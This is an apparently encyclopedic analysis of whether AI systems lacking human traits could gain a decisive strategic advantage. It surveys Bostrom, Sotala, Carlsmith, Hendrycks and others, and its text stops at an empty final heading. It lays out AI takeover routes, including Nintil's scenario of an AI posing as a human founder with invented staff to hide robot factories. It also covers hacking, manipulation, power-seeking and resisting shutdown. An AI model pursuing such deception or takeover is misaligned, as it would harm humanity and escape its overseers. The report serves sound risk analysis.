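# Whether an AI Would Need Human Abilities to Gain a Decisive Strategic Advantage

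## Decisive strategic advantage and the argument from a missing ability

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals, in technology and other respects, large enough that its holder could take control of the whole world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence. Much of the debate about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether an AI, or the people who direct one, could ever gain such a lead.

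A common reason to doubt that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage is that AI systems lack something humans have. Critics name different traits, such as a body, curiosity, common sense, or a memory that lasts from one day to the next, but their reasoning is much the same. The AI lacks the trait, nobody could dominate the world without it, and so the AI could not dominate the world. This report calls this the argument from a missing ability. Judging it requires some care because several of its terms have more than one meaning in the literature.

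### Basic terms

Complete control of the world is a demanding standard. An attack that wiped out both most of humanity and the attacking AI would not meet it. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, therefore adds a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage, which is an edge big enough to put human society at catastrophic risk. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. The difference matters because an AI might need a particular ability to rule the world but could wreck a large part of it without that ability. Sotala gives the example of a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal, who could start a third world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

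How much ability an AI needs to gain a decisive advantage also depends on what others can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligent AI, states that "advantage is necessarily relative." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with a series of capability levels. A state with very advanced AI might dominate rivals that have only today's systems, but not rivals that are slightly behind it. Similarly, Sotala argues that how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on how good the world is at biological defence. A list of abilities can therefore be sufficient for dominance only given certain rivals, defences and resources.

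Even with hindsight it is hard to say who has held a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. One reader suggested that the United States held such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb, when no other country had the bomb. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few cities might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace commented that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so.

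Her comment raises the question of who would hold the advantage. It may be a single AI, several AIs, or people who direct AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by this question. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humans lose control of the AI and eventually of their future. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but does not let any one actor prevail over the rest. Sotala describes a mixed case, in which a company officially takes only advice from an AI, but the advice has never been wrong and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. In one of his scenarios, a company guided in this way becomes the dominant world power, and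 it is unclear whether the company or the AI holds the advantage.

The argument from a missing ability applies mainly to AI systems that act on their own behalf, whether against human opposition or without human knowledge. It is much weaker when people hold the advantage. A government has soldiers, factories and the common sense of its officials, so it hardly matters that the AI it uses has none of these.

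Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ and researchers dispute whether general intelligence is one thing or many. Amadori and colleagues use the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Bostrom defines superintelligence, a stronger notion, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, grades performance separately in each domain. A machine may be subhuman, about as good as most humans, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman (better than every human by a clear margin), or optimal (impossible to improve on). He defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or at least optimal in all cognitive domains. The definition includes optimal performance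 because in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe, even perfect play cannot beat a competent human.

The small difference between "virtually every" and "all" affects the argument. A superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense lacks no cognitive ability, by definition, so a critic could only argue that it lacks something non-cognitive, such as a body. In Bostrom's sense, a few cognitive gaps could remain. Most of the debate, however, concerns AI that meets neither definition and is superhuman in some domains but subhuman in others, an unevenness that writers on AI often call jaggedness. Sotala points out that an AI might have exactly the abilities that a world takeover requires. Such an AI would be dangerous without being a superintelligence. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities, and several authors have published lists of them.

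### The argument and its ancestor

Written out, the argument from a missing ability has two premises and a conclusion:

- The lack premise: AI systems do not have ability X.
- The necessity premise: nobody can gain a decisive strategic advantage without X.
- The conclusion: AI systems cannot gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If the premise that AI lacks X is about today's systems, so is the conclusion. A critic who wants to conclude that no AI will ever dominate the world needs the much stronger premise that no AI will ever have X, and evidence about today's systems supports that premise only indirectly.

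Arguments from a missing ability are older than the worry about AI world domination. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He called one group of the objections he expected "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing listed examples of X, including being kind, having initiative, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

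Turing's main reply was that people usually offer no support for such claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served one narrow purpose each, and varied little in their behaviour, and that they concluded all machines must be like this. He traced many of the limits to small storage. Until fairly recently, he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare, whereas the computer then running at Manchester could hold about 165,000 binary digits. If a limit is caused by too little storage, there is no reason to expect it in a machine with plenty.

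Turing also addressed some of the supposed disabilities individually. To the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, he was tempted to answer, "Are they any the worse for that?" He then distinguished mechanical faults from false conclusions, and saw no reason why a machine could not reach a false conclusion. He thought many of these objections were really about consciousness. In his view, describing a method by which a machine could do what it supposedly cannot would not impress the objector, to whom any such method would seem rather base because it is mechanical.

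This reply mostly addresses the lack premise. It works well against a critic who cannot explain why machines lack X, but less well against an engineer who can explain why a particular design forgets everything between sessions, since that engineer is not generalising from old machines. Turing's diagnosis of the limits of machines in 1950 also does not guarantee that the cause of some later limit will be as easy to remove.

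An earlier remark in Turing's paper is more useful for assessing the necessity premise. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, so he designed the imitation game to make these disabilities irrelevant. A struggle for world power has no rules that settle which disabilities count, so the critic has to show that each missing trait matters. Some traits may matter indirectly. Turing allowed that an inability to enjoy strawberries and cream, which looks frivolous, might make friendship between people and machines more difficult. Similarly, a gap that looks trivial could weaken an AI's position if it made people unwilling to trust it.

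The necessity premise probably gets much of its appeal from the human case. If distinctive human traits made humans dominant, any successor would seem to need the same traits. Bostrom himself credits human dominance to capabilities that the brains of other animals lack, and Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, had already argued that humanity owes its position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. But the human case shows at most that one set of traits was enough for one species under the conditions of its own history. It does not show that every trait in the set was necessary, still less that any other set would have to include it. The same caution applies to Bostrom's side of the debate. Human brains came with hands, voices and other humans to learn from, so the human case cannot by itself establish that intelligence alone is enough.

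### Testing the necessity premise

A sufficient set is a group of abilities and resources that together would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage in given circumstances. There may be many such sets, and an ability is necessary only if it belongs to all of them. It is therefore harder to prove that an ability is necessary than to refute it, because a proof must show that every sufficient set includes the ability, and a single exception is enough to refute the claim.

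Consider an invented world in which exactly three routes lead to a decisive advantage:

- The money route combines planning, persuasion and money.
- The robot route combines planning, hacking and robots.
- The weapons route combines planning, weapons research and hired labour.

If the AI has no robots, it can still use the money and weapons routes, so robots are useful in this world but not necessary. If it can't plan, no route remains, because all three sets include planning. Planning is the only necessary ability here, so an AI without robots, or without money, or without a talent for hacking could still succeed.

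The argument from a missing ability assumes that there is only one route to dominance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the corresponding mistake in models of risk. It discusses five properties of an AI system (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) and stresses that these are "not a checklist". Multiplying all the factors together assumes that each is necessary, since a single zero makes the product zero. The paper holds that this assumption needs a separate justification for each pathway. Persistence, for example, is not always required, because a one-time action can have lasting consequences even if the system stops running straight afterwards. In the invented world, multiplication is appropriate within a route, where every listed ability has to be present, but not across routes, where one success is enough.

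So far each route has been treated as either open or closed. In practice nobody knows which routes would work, so it is more natural to give each one a probability. Suppose, again for illustration, that the money route has a 10 per cent chance of being open, and the robot and weapons routes have a 5 per cent chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are closed is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, so the chance that at least one is open is about 19 per cent. Without the robot route, that chance falls to 1 − (0.90 × 0.95), or 14.5 per cent.

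Without robots, the risk is lower by a little under a quarter. This suggests a more modest and more defensible version of the critic's claim, that a missing ability is a reason to lower the risk estimate according to how much of the risk required that ability. The estimate should fall to zero only if every route required it.

It is a strong assumption that the routes are independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to make it for their own pathways. All three invented routes require planning, so an AI that plans badly will probably fail at each of them. Alert governments and well-defended institutions might also block several routes at once. Progress along one route can also help an AI along another. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that the scenarios it distinguishes are not mutually exclusive, and that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might at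 some point find a way to make itself far more powerful.

The table below keeps the chances of the money, robot and weapons routes at 10, 5 and 5 per cent and changes only the relation between them. The row on shared planning assumes a 20 per cent chance that the AI plans well enough for any route to work. If it does, the routes have independent chances of 50, 25 and 25 per cent of being open, and if it does not, all three are closed.

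| Relation between the routes | At least one open | At least one open, without robots |
|---|---|---|
| No two are ever open together | 20% | 15% |
| Independent | 18.8% | 14.5% |
| All depend on good planning | 14.4% | 12.5% |
| Robot and weapons routes open only when the money route is | 10% | 10% |

The more the routes tend to open together, the lower the overall risk and the less the robots matter. In the bottom row they do not matter at all, because the money route is available whenever the robot route would have been. Correlation therefore helps the critic by lowering the total risk, but it also hurts the critic's case by making most individual gaps less important, and whatever the routes have in common more important.

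One kind of correlation plainly helps the critic. A missing ability may be a symptom of a deeper weakness. If an AI has no working robots because it understands physical processes poorly, the same weakness would probably hurt its weapons research, so the odds on the weapons route should fall too. If they fell from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one route is open would fall from 14.5 per cent to about 11.8 per cent, assuming the money and weapons routes are independent. A critic therefore has a stronger case if they can explain why the ability is missing.

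### Narrow traits and broad traits

Whether the argument succeeds also depends on how the critic describes the missing trait. If the trait is having hands, the lack premise is true of most AI systems, but the necessity premise is very hard to believe, because a person or an AI can operate machinery remotely or pay somebody else to do the work. If the critic instead describes the trait more broadly, as "some way to move matter", the necessity premise looks right, since nobody could dominate the world without affecting physical things. But the lack premise is then false of any AI that can send instructions to a machine or a willing person, because it can move matter through them.

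The same problem arises with memory. If the word means human memory, stored in the same system that does the thinking, an AI may well lack it, but written notes might serve instead. If it means any way of carrying information forward, long campaigns surely require it, but a file on a disk provides it. The critic therefore faces a dilemma, because a narrowly described trait is seldom necessary, and an AI seldom lacks a trait described broadly enough to be necessary.

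In the strategic literature, the necessary conditions for a decisive advantage tend to be broad. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a superintelligent AI could give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* considers a similar condition, a swift and very substantial lead that would defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps through new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions. These conditions describe an effect the holder would have to bring about, and more than one mix of abilities might produce it. They are still serious obstacles, so a sceptic may do better to argue that no AI could overcome nuclear deterrence than to rely on AI's lack of a body.

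The dilemma describes a pattern that may have exceptions. AI systems could lack a trait of moderate breadth that every route to a decisive strategic advantage requires. Planning is such a trait in the invented world. If a critic showed that some AI could not plan over long periods, and that every route requires such planning, the critic would have a sound argument about that AI.

The critic's best answer, however, is that several gaps in the AI's abilities or resources may together block every route, although none would do so alone. Suppose the AI in the example cannot keep money, has no robots, and cannot find workers who will do what it asks. Money, robots and hired labour each appear in only one of the three sets, so none of them is necessary, but an AI that lacks all three has no route left.

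Gaps may also be partial. An AI that gets each step of a ten-step route right nine times in ten will complete the route about 35 per cent of the time, if the steps are independent and it cannot retry. If it gets each step right only seven times in ten, it will complete the route less than 3 per cent of the time. Moderate unreliability in a few widely used abilities could therefore make success improbable on every route, even if no ability is entirely missing.

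Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a broadly similar argument in the discussion that KatjaGrace opened, though he named no missing human trait. He argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He added that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to lose its assets to force than to seize everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

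One reader in the same discussion cited Cortés and Pizarro as leaders who conquered empires with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had relied on hostages, on diseases they carried by accident, and on large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that an AGI would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AGI as strategic adviser to one of them. If he is right, a critic has to count only what the AI would still lack with the help of allies, employees and dupes. But the objectors have a point that the Spaniards' help was partly luck, and an AI could not count on something like a smallpox epidemic to weaken its opponents.

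The combined argument also needs more evidence than the simple one, because it requires some knowledge of which routes exist, and little is known about that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions what level of intelligence a decisive advantage would take, whether cyber attacks would be sufficient, and whether extreme powers of persuasion could replace physical force. Sotala expects that some dangerous combinations of abilities have not been thought of yet. A critic cannot rule out routes that nobody has identified. But the mere possibility of such routes is weak evidence that an AI could take one, and Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the other steps.

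Finally, all the gaps have to last at the same time. In the invented world, the AI is harmless only while it lacks money, robots and workers. If it learns to hold money, it regains its most likely route, even if it still lacks robots.

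## Which abilities would be enough

Several authors have listed the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. Their lists have three to six items and overlap only in part. Much of the disagreement arises because some asked what would let an AI take over the world, while others asked what would let an AI, or somebody using one, kill a great many people. Abilities that are enough for mass killing may be far from enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

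### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's book contains a list of six. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the online reading group on the book, summarises them together with the use an AI might make of each:

- Intelligence amplification, to improve its own mind.
- Strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation, to win support and escape human control.
- Hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure.
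- Technology research, to create military force and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity, to earn the money that a takeover would cost.

Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers. An AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the rest of global civilisation combined in that area. An AI that hacks better than any living person would not qualify unless it also outdid the world's security engineers working together with all their software. This strict definition makes it more plausible that a superpower would be enough for dominance, but it also means an AI is less likely ever to get one.

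Most of the difficulty comes from opposition. Bostrom considers what a patient, careful and internally coordinated agent with no opponents would need to take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks human intelligence would be enough, as would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. An AI on Earth would also need whatever it takes to overcome human opposition, which depends on the people as much as on the AI.

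All six superpowers are cognitive. Hardware and military force come into the list only as things that the AI would steal or build.

### Getting one ability from another

An AI might not need all six superpowers at the start, because it could use some to acquire the rest. In Bostrom's main scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and gradually takes over most of that work. As its intelligence grows, it develops whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret before carrying out its plan openly. On this view, an AI that was very good at AI research but awkward with people could build its own social skills.

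One reader in the group argued that other starting points would also work. An AI with a superhuman gift for manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. An AI that was good at business or hacking could pay them to do so, if it was about as persuasive as a person. The reader thought this would take only basic human-level strategy. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post from the same group, Bostrom similarly holds that different kinds of superintelligence are good at different tasks, but that each could ultimately lead to the others, so they can all indirectly do the same things.

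If an AI can use some abilities to gain others this easily, its lack of a particular ability is a much weaker reason to think it could not take over. A takeover might require persuasion at some stage, and an AI might be unable to persuade people today, but a critic would still have to show that it could not learn to do so along the way. An AI may need far fewer abilities at the start than by the end.

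However, conversion may not be so easy. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that an AI improving itself very fast would have to learn about people with almost no interaction with them, and so might not become a superhuman strategist within realistic limits on resources. The post treats this as implausible but does not rule it out. A member of the reading group pointed out that much military and technical knowledge is secret, and that an AI would have to earn trust before anyone shared it. Projects that proceed by trial and error also take time, during which a competing project might take off.

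People may also refuse to let the conversion happen. Another reader imagined an AI that could only trade on financial markets but did it well enough to acquire a large share of the world's assets. The reply was that governments would shut the electronic exchanges and make traders sign paper contracts in person rather than let a single actor become so dominant. That seems right if the AI's gains are conspicuous, but it is less convincing if the AI makes its money in ordinary businesses whose customers and employees want them to continue.

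*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts the more basic assumption that intelligence leads to power. Bostrom notes that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis objects that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. A supercomputer might be to us as a man is to a mouse, but it might also be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The objection has some force against the idea that intelligence brings power automatically, but less against Bostrom's list, since hacking, manipulation and economic productivity are abilities to get particular things, not just larger amounts of intelligence.

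### Abilities that do damage

Sotala's list of crucial capabilities is shorter than Bostrom's. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare because an AI could use them to inflict major damage. The list omits planning, economic productivity and general technology research, though Sotala does not claim that it is complete.

These omissions make sense if the outcome is a major strategic advantage, but they would be strange if it were ruling the world, because an AI with only these three abilities might wreck a society without being able to run anything afterwards. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, argues that this matters for biological weapons because an AI would at first have to work with humans to get physical resources, so a deadly pandemic would harm its own prospects. The AI could threaten to cause one, but a credible threat might reveal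 its existence to governments. Biological weapons would be more useful to it once it had a power base that did not depend on people.

Sotala's point that the dangerous level of an ability depends on the world's defences applies well beyond biology. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security and advanced AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in biology because developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen. They argue that attackers also have the advantage in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Frequently updated software is a harder target. The same level of hacking skill might therefore be enough against a neglected water plant but useless against a well-kept data centre. The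 level that counts as dangerous could also fall without any progress in AI if defences decayed.

An AI might also act before it was strong enough to win. Sotala describes a situation with several AI systems, each of which could gain a decisive advantage if it prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely another is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its chances are highest, even if they are slim. An AI's inability to dominate the world thus does not mean that it will not try, and a failed attempt could still kill very many people.

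Hendrycks and his co-authors single out highly sophisticated cyberattack capabilities, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They want policy to depend on progress in these three areas rather than on whether an AI counts as AGI. They consider that term too vague to base decisions on, because an AI system may be excellent at one task and very bad at a similar one. They note that an AI could be a national security concern even if it could not fold clothes or drive a car.

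The paper lists these abilities as warning signs and does not claim that together they would be enough for world domination. It treats skill in cyberattacks and virology as important largely because it would let terrorists do what only states could do before. But autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence and, with it, what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, in which one state completely dominates its rivals. By the paper's arithmetic, even a tenfold speed-up of AI research would compress a decade of progress into a year.

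But Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage any project heading for a strategic monopoly, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. If they are right, autonomous AI research is enough for dominance only if rivals do not notice it in time or cannot stop it. That depends on the rivals' intelligence services and weapons, so no AI ability could guarantee it.

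### Carlsmith's three properties

A system can be highly skilled without using its skills to gain power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, therefore combines skill with two properties that concern how a system chooses its actions. He examines AI systems that have all three of the following:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
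- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request may not be planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it may not have written the plan to promote any objective of its own. A strategically aware planner could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions to choose what to do.

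Carlsmith's argument does not require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, and it does not assume that the system can modify itself or keep learning while in use. The system's objectives need not be simple or constant, and it may consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself. A critic who argues that AI cannot dominate because it lacks lasting memory or a unified self would therefore have to show that planning or strategic awareness requires that trait.

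Carlsmith does not claim that these three properties are sufficient. He writes in a footnote that he is erring on the side of conditions that are necessary for the risk, and that his definition covers some systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively. He has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

His probabilities suggest the same conclusion. In 2021 he estimated a chance of about 65 per cent that such systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, but only about 5 per cent that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. This implies a roughly 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if the systems become possible and affordable. The gap partly reflects the systems' abilities, but also whether anyone builds them, whether their objectives are faulty, and whether people correct the problem in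 time. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe to more than 10 per cent.

He also includes planning and strategic awareness because they help explain why an AI would seek power, as well as how it might get it. He worries that an agent with almost any objective will find power useful for achieving it, but this applies only to systems that plan with some understanding of what power would do for them.

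### Strategic skill as the main ability

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* focuses on one broad ability, strategic action in the real world. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" AI agents, which are better at this than the best groups of humans. The skills it refers to are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. At present these include predicting how individuals and groups will behave, persuading people, delegating work, building coalitions, and making multi-year plans and adapting them as things change.

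On this account, an AI can lack any other ability as long as others can provide it. For example, an AI that is worse than people at solving a Rubik's Cube with physical hands can pay or persuade a human to solve any cube it needs solved. The same reasoning applies to many of the traits that critics mention, provided that people with those traits are available and will do what the AI asks. Yampolskiy (2020) makes a similar claim in *Human ≠ AGI*, without listing the required abilities. He argues that humans are not general intelligences, and that an AI needs only to surpass them in a few strategic domains to be dangerous.

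The LessWrong post accepts that strategic skill is about as vague as the other milestones. Strategic skill is also more a bundle of abilities than a single one. An AI that misjudged what people find normal, offensive, or worth reporting to the police would be bad at persuading people and building coalitions. Some of the missing traits may therefore be part of the abilities on the lists, and this is particularly likely for common sense. An AI might still need common sense even if a list doesn't name it.

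### Nintil's scenarios without the science fiction

Nintil's essay is the most deliberate attempt to see how little an AI would need. It criticizes the literature for often explaining an AI's victory by advanced nanotechnology, repeated self-improvement, or a power to convince anyone of anything. Many readers find these implausible and dismiss the whole subject. The essay therefore assumes that nanotechnology never gets beyond what biology can already do, that the AI is close to the best it can ever be from the beginning, that it manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist, and that no undiscovered science would give it radically new weapons.

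The AI keeps three advantages. It is fast, it starts with all public information and forgets nothing it learns afterwards, and it can work out plans too complex for people to devise in a reasonable time. Nintil illustrates the combination with an imaginary version of Google. Companies waste much of their effort because employees have to specialise, hold meetings and resolve disagreements. Nintil argues that, given enough time, Google could threaten humanity's existence if all its employees could read each other's thoughts, remember as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster.

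The scenarios show how such an AI might turn these advantages into power. In one, it breaks into a department store's internal records and recognises the name of a key person in the American nuclear chain of command, an opening that an ordinary hacker might not think of. In another, it offers people rewards, perhaps in a cryptocurrency, for carrying out tasks in the physical world. It might also interfere with military equipment while manufacturers are building it.

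In the most developed scenario, the AI founds a company by posing as a reclusive engineer who has inherited money and wants to build robots. It hires a chief of staff who never meets the founder and handles whatever has to happen in person. It invents colleagues on the company's internal messaging system so that the real employees do not wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots work, they run the factory, and the AI spreads its factories over several countries and companies to avoid detection.

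The essay's main achievement is to describe a route that uses neither nanotechnology nor an intelligence explosion, and in which each step is something people already do, or nearly do. A critic therefore cannot dismiss the risk merely by rejecting those two ideas. But the essay does not show that the route would probably work. It assigns no probabilities to the steps, assumes that all safeguards have failed, and gives the AI an openly hostile goal from the start. It also concedes that someone would eventually notice a factory run by human-level robots, that without nanotechnology the AI needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and that developing good robots may require trial and error and on-site experts.

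Nintil believes that intelligence brings diminishing returns in a noisy world, and expects an AI to predict large social processes about as well as a very clever person with good software. On this view, an AI could not start a civil war through some obscure chain of causes. Its advantage in planning must come mostly from speed and breadth, since it can devise and revise many ordinary plans while its opponents are still discussing one.

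The essay adds speed, memory and planning to a mind that it assumes can already do any cognitive task a living human can do, and this assumption is important for the argument from a missing ability. The essay does allow that the AI might be unable to write poetry, bake or fold clothes, but it defines the AI as having a far more accurate model of the world than humans have in the areas that matter for competing over resources. An AI with that model has no serious gap in common sense. So the scenarios answer critics who think that dominance requires more than human abilities, but they leave open whether an AI could dominate with less than human abilities in some important area.

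The essay also acknowledges that what an AI can do depends on its surroundings. If somebody sent the same AI, in its data centre, back to the middle of the Amazonian jungle, it could do nothing of interest, and in seventeenth-century London it might be severely constrained. Its abilities would be the same, but there would be no networks to break into, no bank accounts to open remotely, no one to rent it more computing power, and few people used to taking instructions from someone they had never seen. The scenarios depend on a society in which strangers deal with each other through screens and an AI can pass for a human by producing text, voice and video. This suggests that people could also make the AI less dangerous by changing its surroundings, and the essay accordingly argues for better cybersecurity and biosecurity alongside work on making AI itself safe.

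### Skill without resources

Some readers made a similar point in the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. One imagined a small, unaligned and unrestricted agent running on a laptop. Without much money, the commenter argued, it would achieve little however well it reasoned, and humanity would not have lost anything. The commenter suspected that even the most capable groups of people are not very powerful without resources, but granted that an AI with $10 billion and better strategy than any human could do a fair amount of damage.

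The author replied that strategic action takes place in a particular situation, so an agent confined to a laptop is strategically superhuman only if it has the means to rival the most capable human groups. This answers the objection. But if having the resources is part of the definition, the claim that strategically superhuman agents are dangerous is close to a truism, and the interesting question is how an agent with the skill would get the resources.

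Earning billions of dollars could be slow. Nintil, discussing an argument by the blogger Curtis Yarvin, mentions that an exceptional trading firm might return 40 per cent a year, though only on a relatively small fund. At that rate, an AI starting with a million dollars would need about 27 years to reach ten billion. Stealing the money might be faster but would attract attention. Yarvin also argues that money buys less political power than people suppose.

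People might, however, hand the resources over. Sotala lists several reasons why an AI's creators might release it or put it in charge of a major corporation, including competitive pressure, confidence that it is safe, ethical conviction, criminal intent, and desperation, as when someone is close to death and has little to lose. An AI that starts out running a large company would skip the slow work of acquiring resources. Whether an AI's abilities give it power therefore depends partly on people's decisions, which cannot be predicted from a list of those abilities.

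A second commenter argued that people will have AI tools too, so the best human groups will improve, and an agent may have to be extraordinarily good to surpass them. The level required might keep rising, so that no AI ever reaches it. The same holds for Bostrom's superpowers, which an AI has only if it outdoes the rest of civilisation, including all the other AI systems that civilisation uses.

The post accepts this possibility in principle but offers little hope for it, because an AI could adopt most of the tools that improve human strategy, except improvements to people themselves, such as brain implants. This reply is plausible for software and methods of organisation, which an AI could often copy, but less so for assets that people can withhold, such as data centres, weapons and legal authority. Human groups with good AI tools and control of these assets would be much harder to beat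 than today's groups, although they would have to keep their tools from working against them.

### Whether any AI could do without planning

The table compares what the authors ask for and what they leave out.

| Account | Abilities on the list | Not required | Outcome in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity | Having all six at the start | Control of the world |
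| Sotala | Social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biological warfare, perhaps others | Superhuman ability in every domain | Catastrophic damage or worse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, autonomous AI research | AGI, everyday physical skills | Grave risks that call for a policy response |
| Carlsmith | Some power-granting skills, agentic planning, strategic awareness | AGI, self-modification, learning while in use | Permanent disempowerment of humanity |
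| *Not all capabilities will be created equal* | Predicting people, social skills, planning and gaining resources over years | AGI, manual skills | A point of no return for humanity |
| Nintil | Speed, memory and planning, added to human-level cognition | Nanotechnology, self-improvement, superhuman persuasion | Existential risk, given enough time |

No list includes a body, curiosity or consciousness. Hacking and influence over people appear repeatedly, probably because they let an AI use machines and workers that belong to others. Planning is on every list that describes how an AI might take power by itself. It is missing only from the lists of Sotala and of Hendrycks and his co-authors, which cover abilities to do damage or speed up research, regardless of who directs their use. Planning is therefore the best candidate for a necessary ability.

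Even so, a person could do the planning. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI that is very good at cyber operations and persuasion but has no aims of its own and cannot manage a long campaign. Officials could set the objectives, divide the campaign into steps, decide when to act and when to hide, and respond when opponents do something unexpected. The Stuxnet malware, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, worked somewhat like this on a small scale, with the people behind it doing all the strategic thinking. If AI systems become highly skilled at single tasks before they become dependable planners, a human with such a system could be dangerous earlier than an AI acting alone.

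The agency and its AI together still have every property on Carlsmith's list, so planning remains necessary for the pair. But it matters in practice that a human does the planning. A human planner can direct only so many systems at once, and has to exchange instructions and reports with them, which investigators might detect. Laws, access controls and police work can also restrain a person in ways that would not restrain an AI. And if the campaign succeeded, the official would hold the advantage, at least at first, so the case does not show that an AI could dominate on its own behalf without planning.

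An AI that plans badly would find it harder to hire a strategist to plan for it than to hire someone to solve a Rubik's Cube. It can tell whether a cube is solved, but to use a strategist it would have to recognise good advice, follow it consistently, and notice if the strategist began to pursue other goals. An AI that can do all this already has a fair amount of strategic ability, and if it cannot, the strategist will probably end up in charge.

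Control might also pass to AI systems without anybody planning it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe companies and armies that hand over more and more decisions to keep up with faster competitors, until people can no longer take the decisions back without ruining themselves. No AI in this scenario needs to scheme to take power or have strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, and the systems would face much less opposition. They would still need to plan well enough to run supply chains and manage departments, or they would not be given that work.

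Planning is therefore close to necessary for a decisive strategic advantage, but someone other than the AI may do it, and an AI that lacks the ability at the start may acquire it later. Writers also disagree about how well an AI would need to plan. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* requires it to plan better than the best human groups. Carlsmith requires only an understanding of power about as good as a human's, and the reader who discussed Bostrom's superpowers thought that basic human strategy would be enough for an AI that was overwhelmingly strong in some other way. Under these lower standards, evidence that AI systems plan less well than the best generals and executives does not show that they plan too badly to succeed.

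## Whether intelligence needs a body

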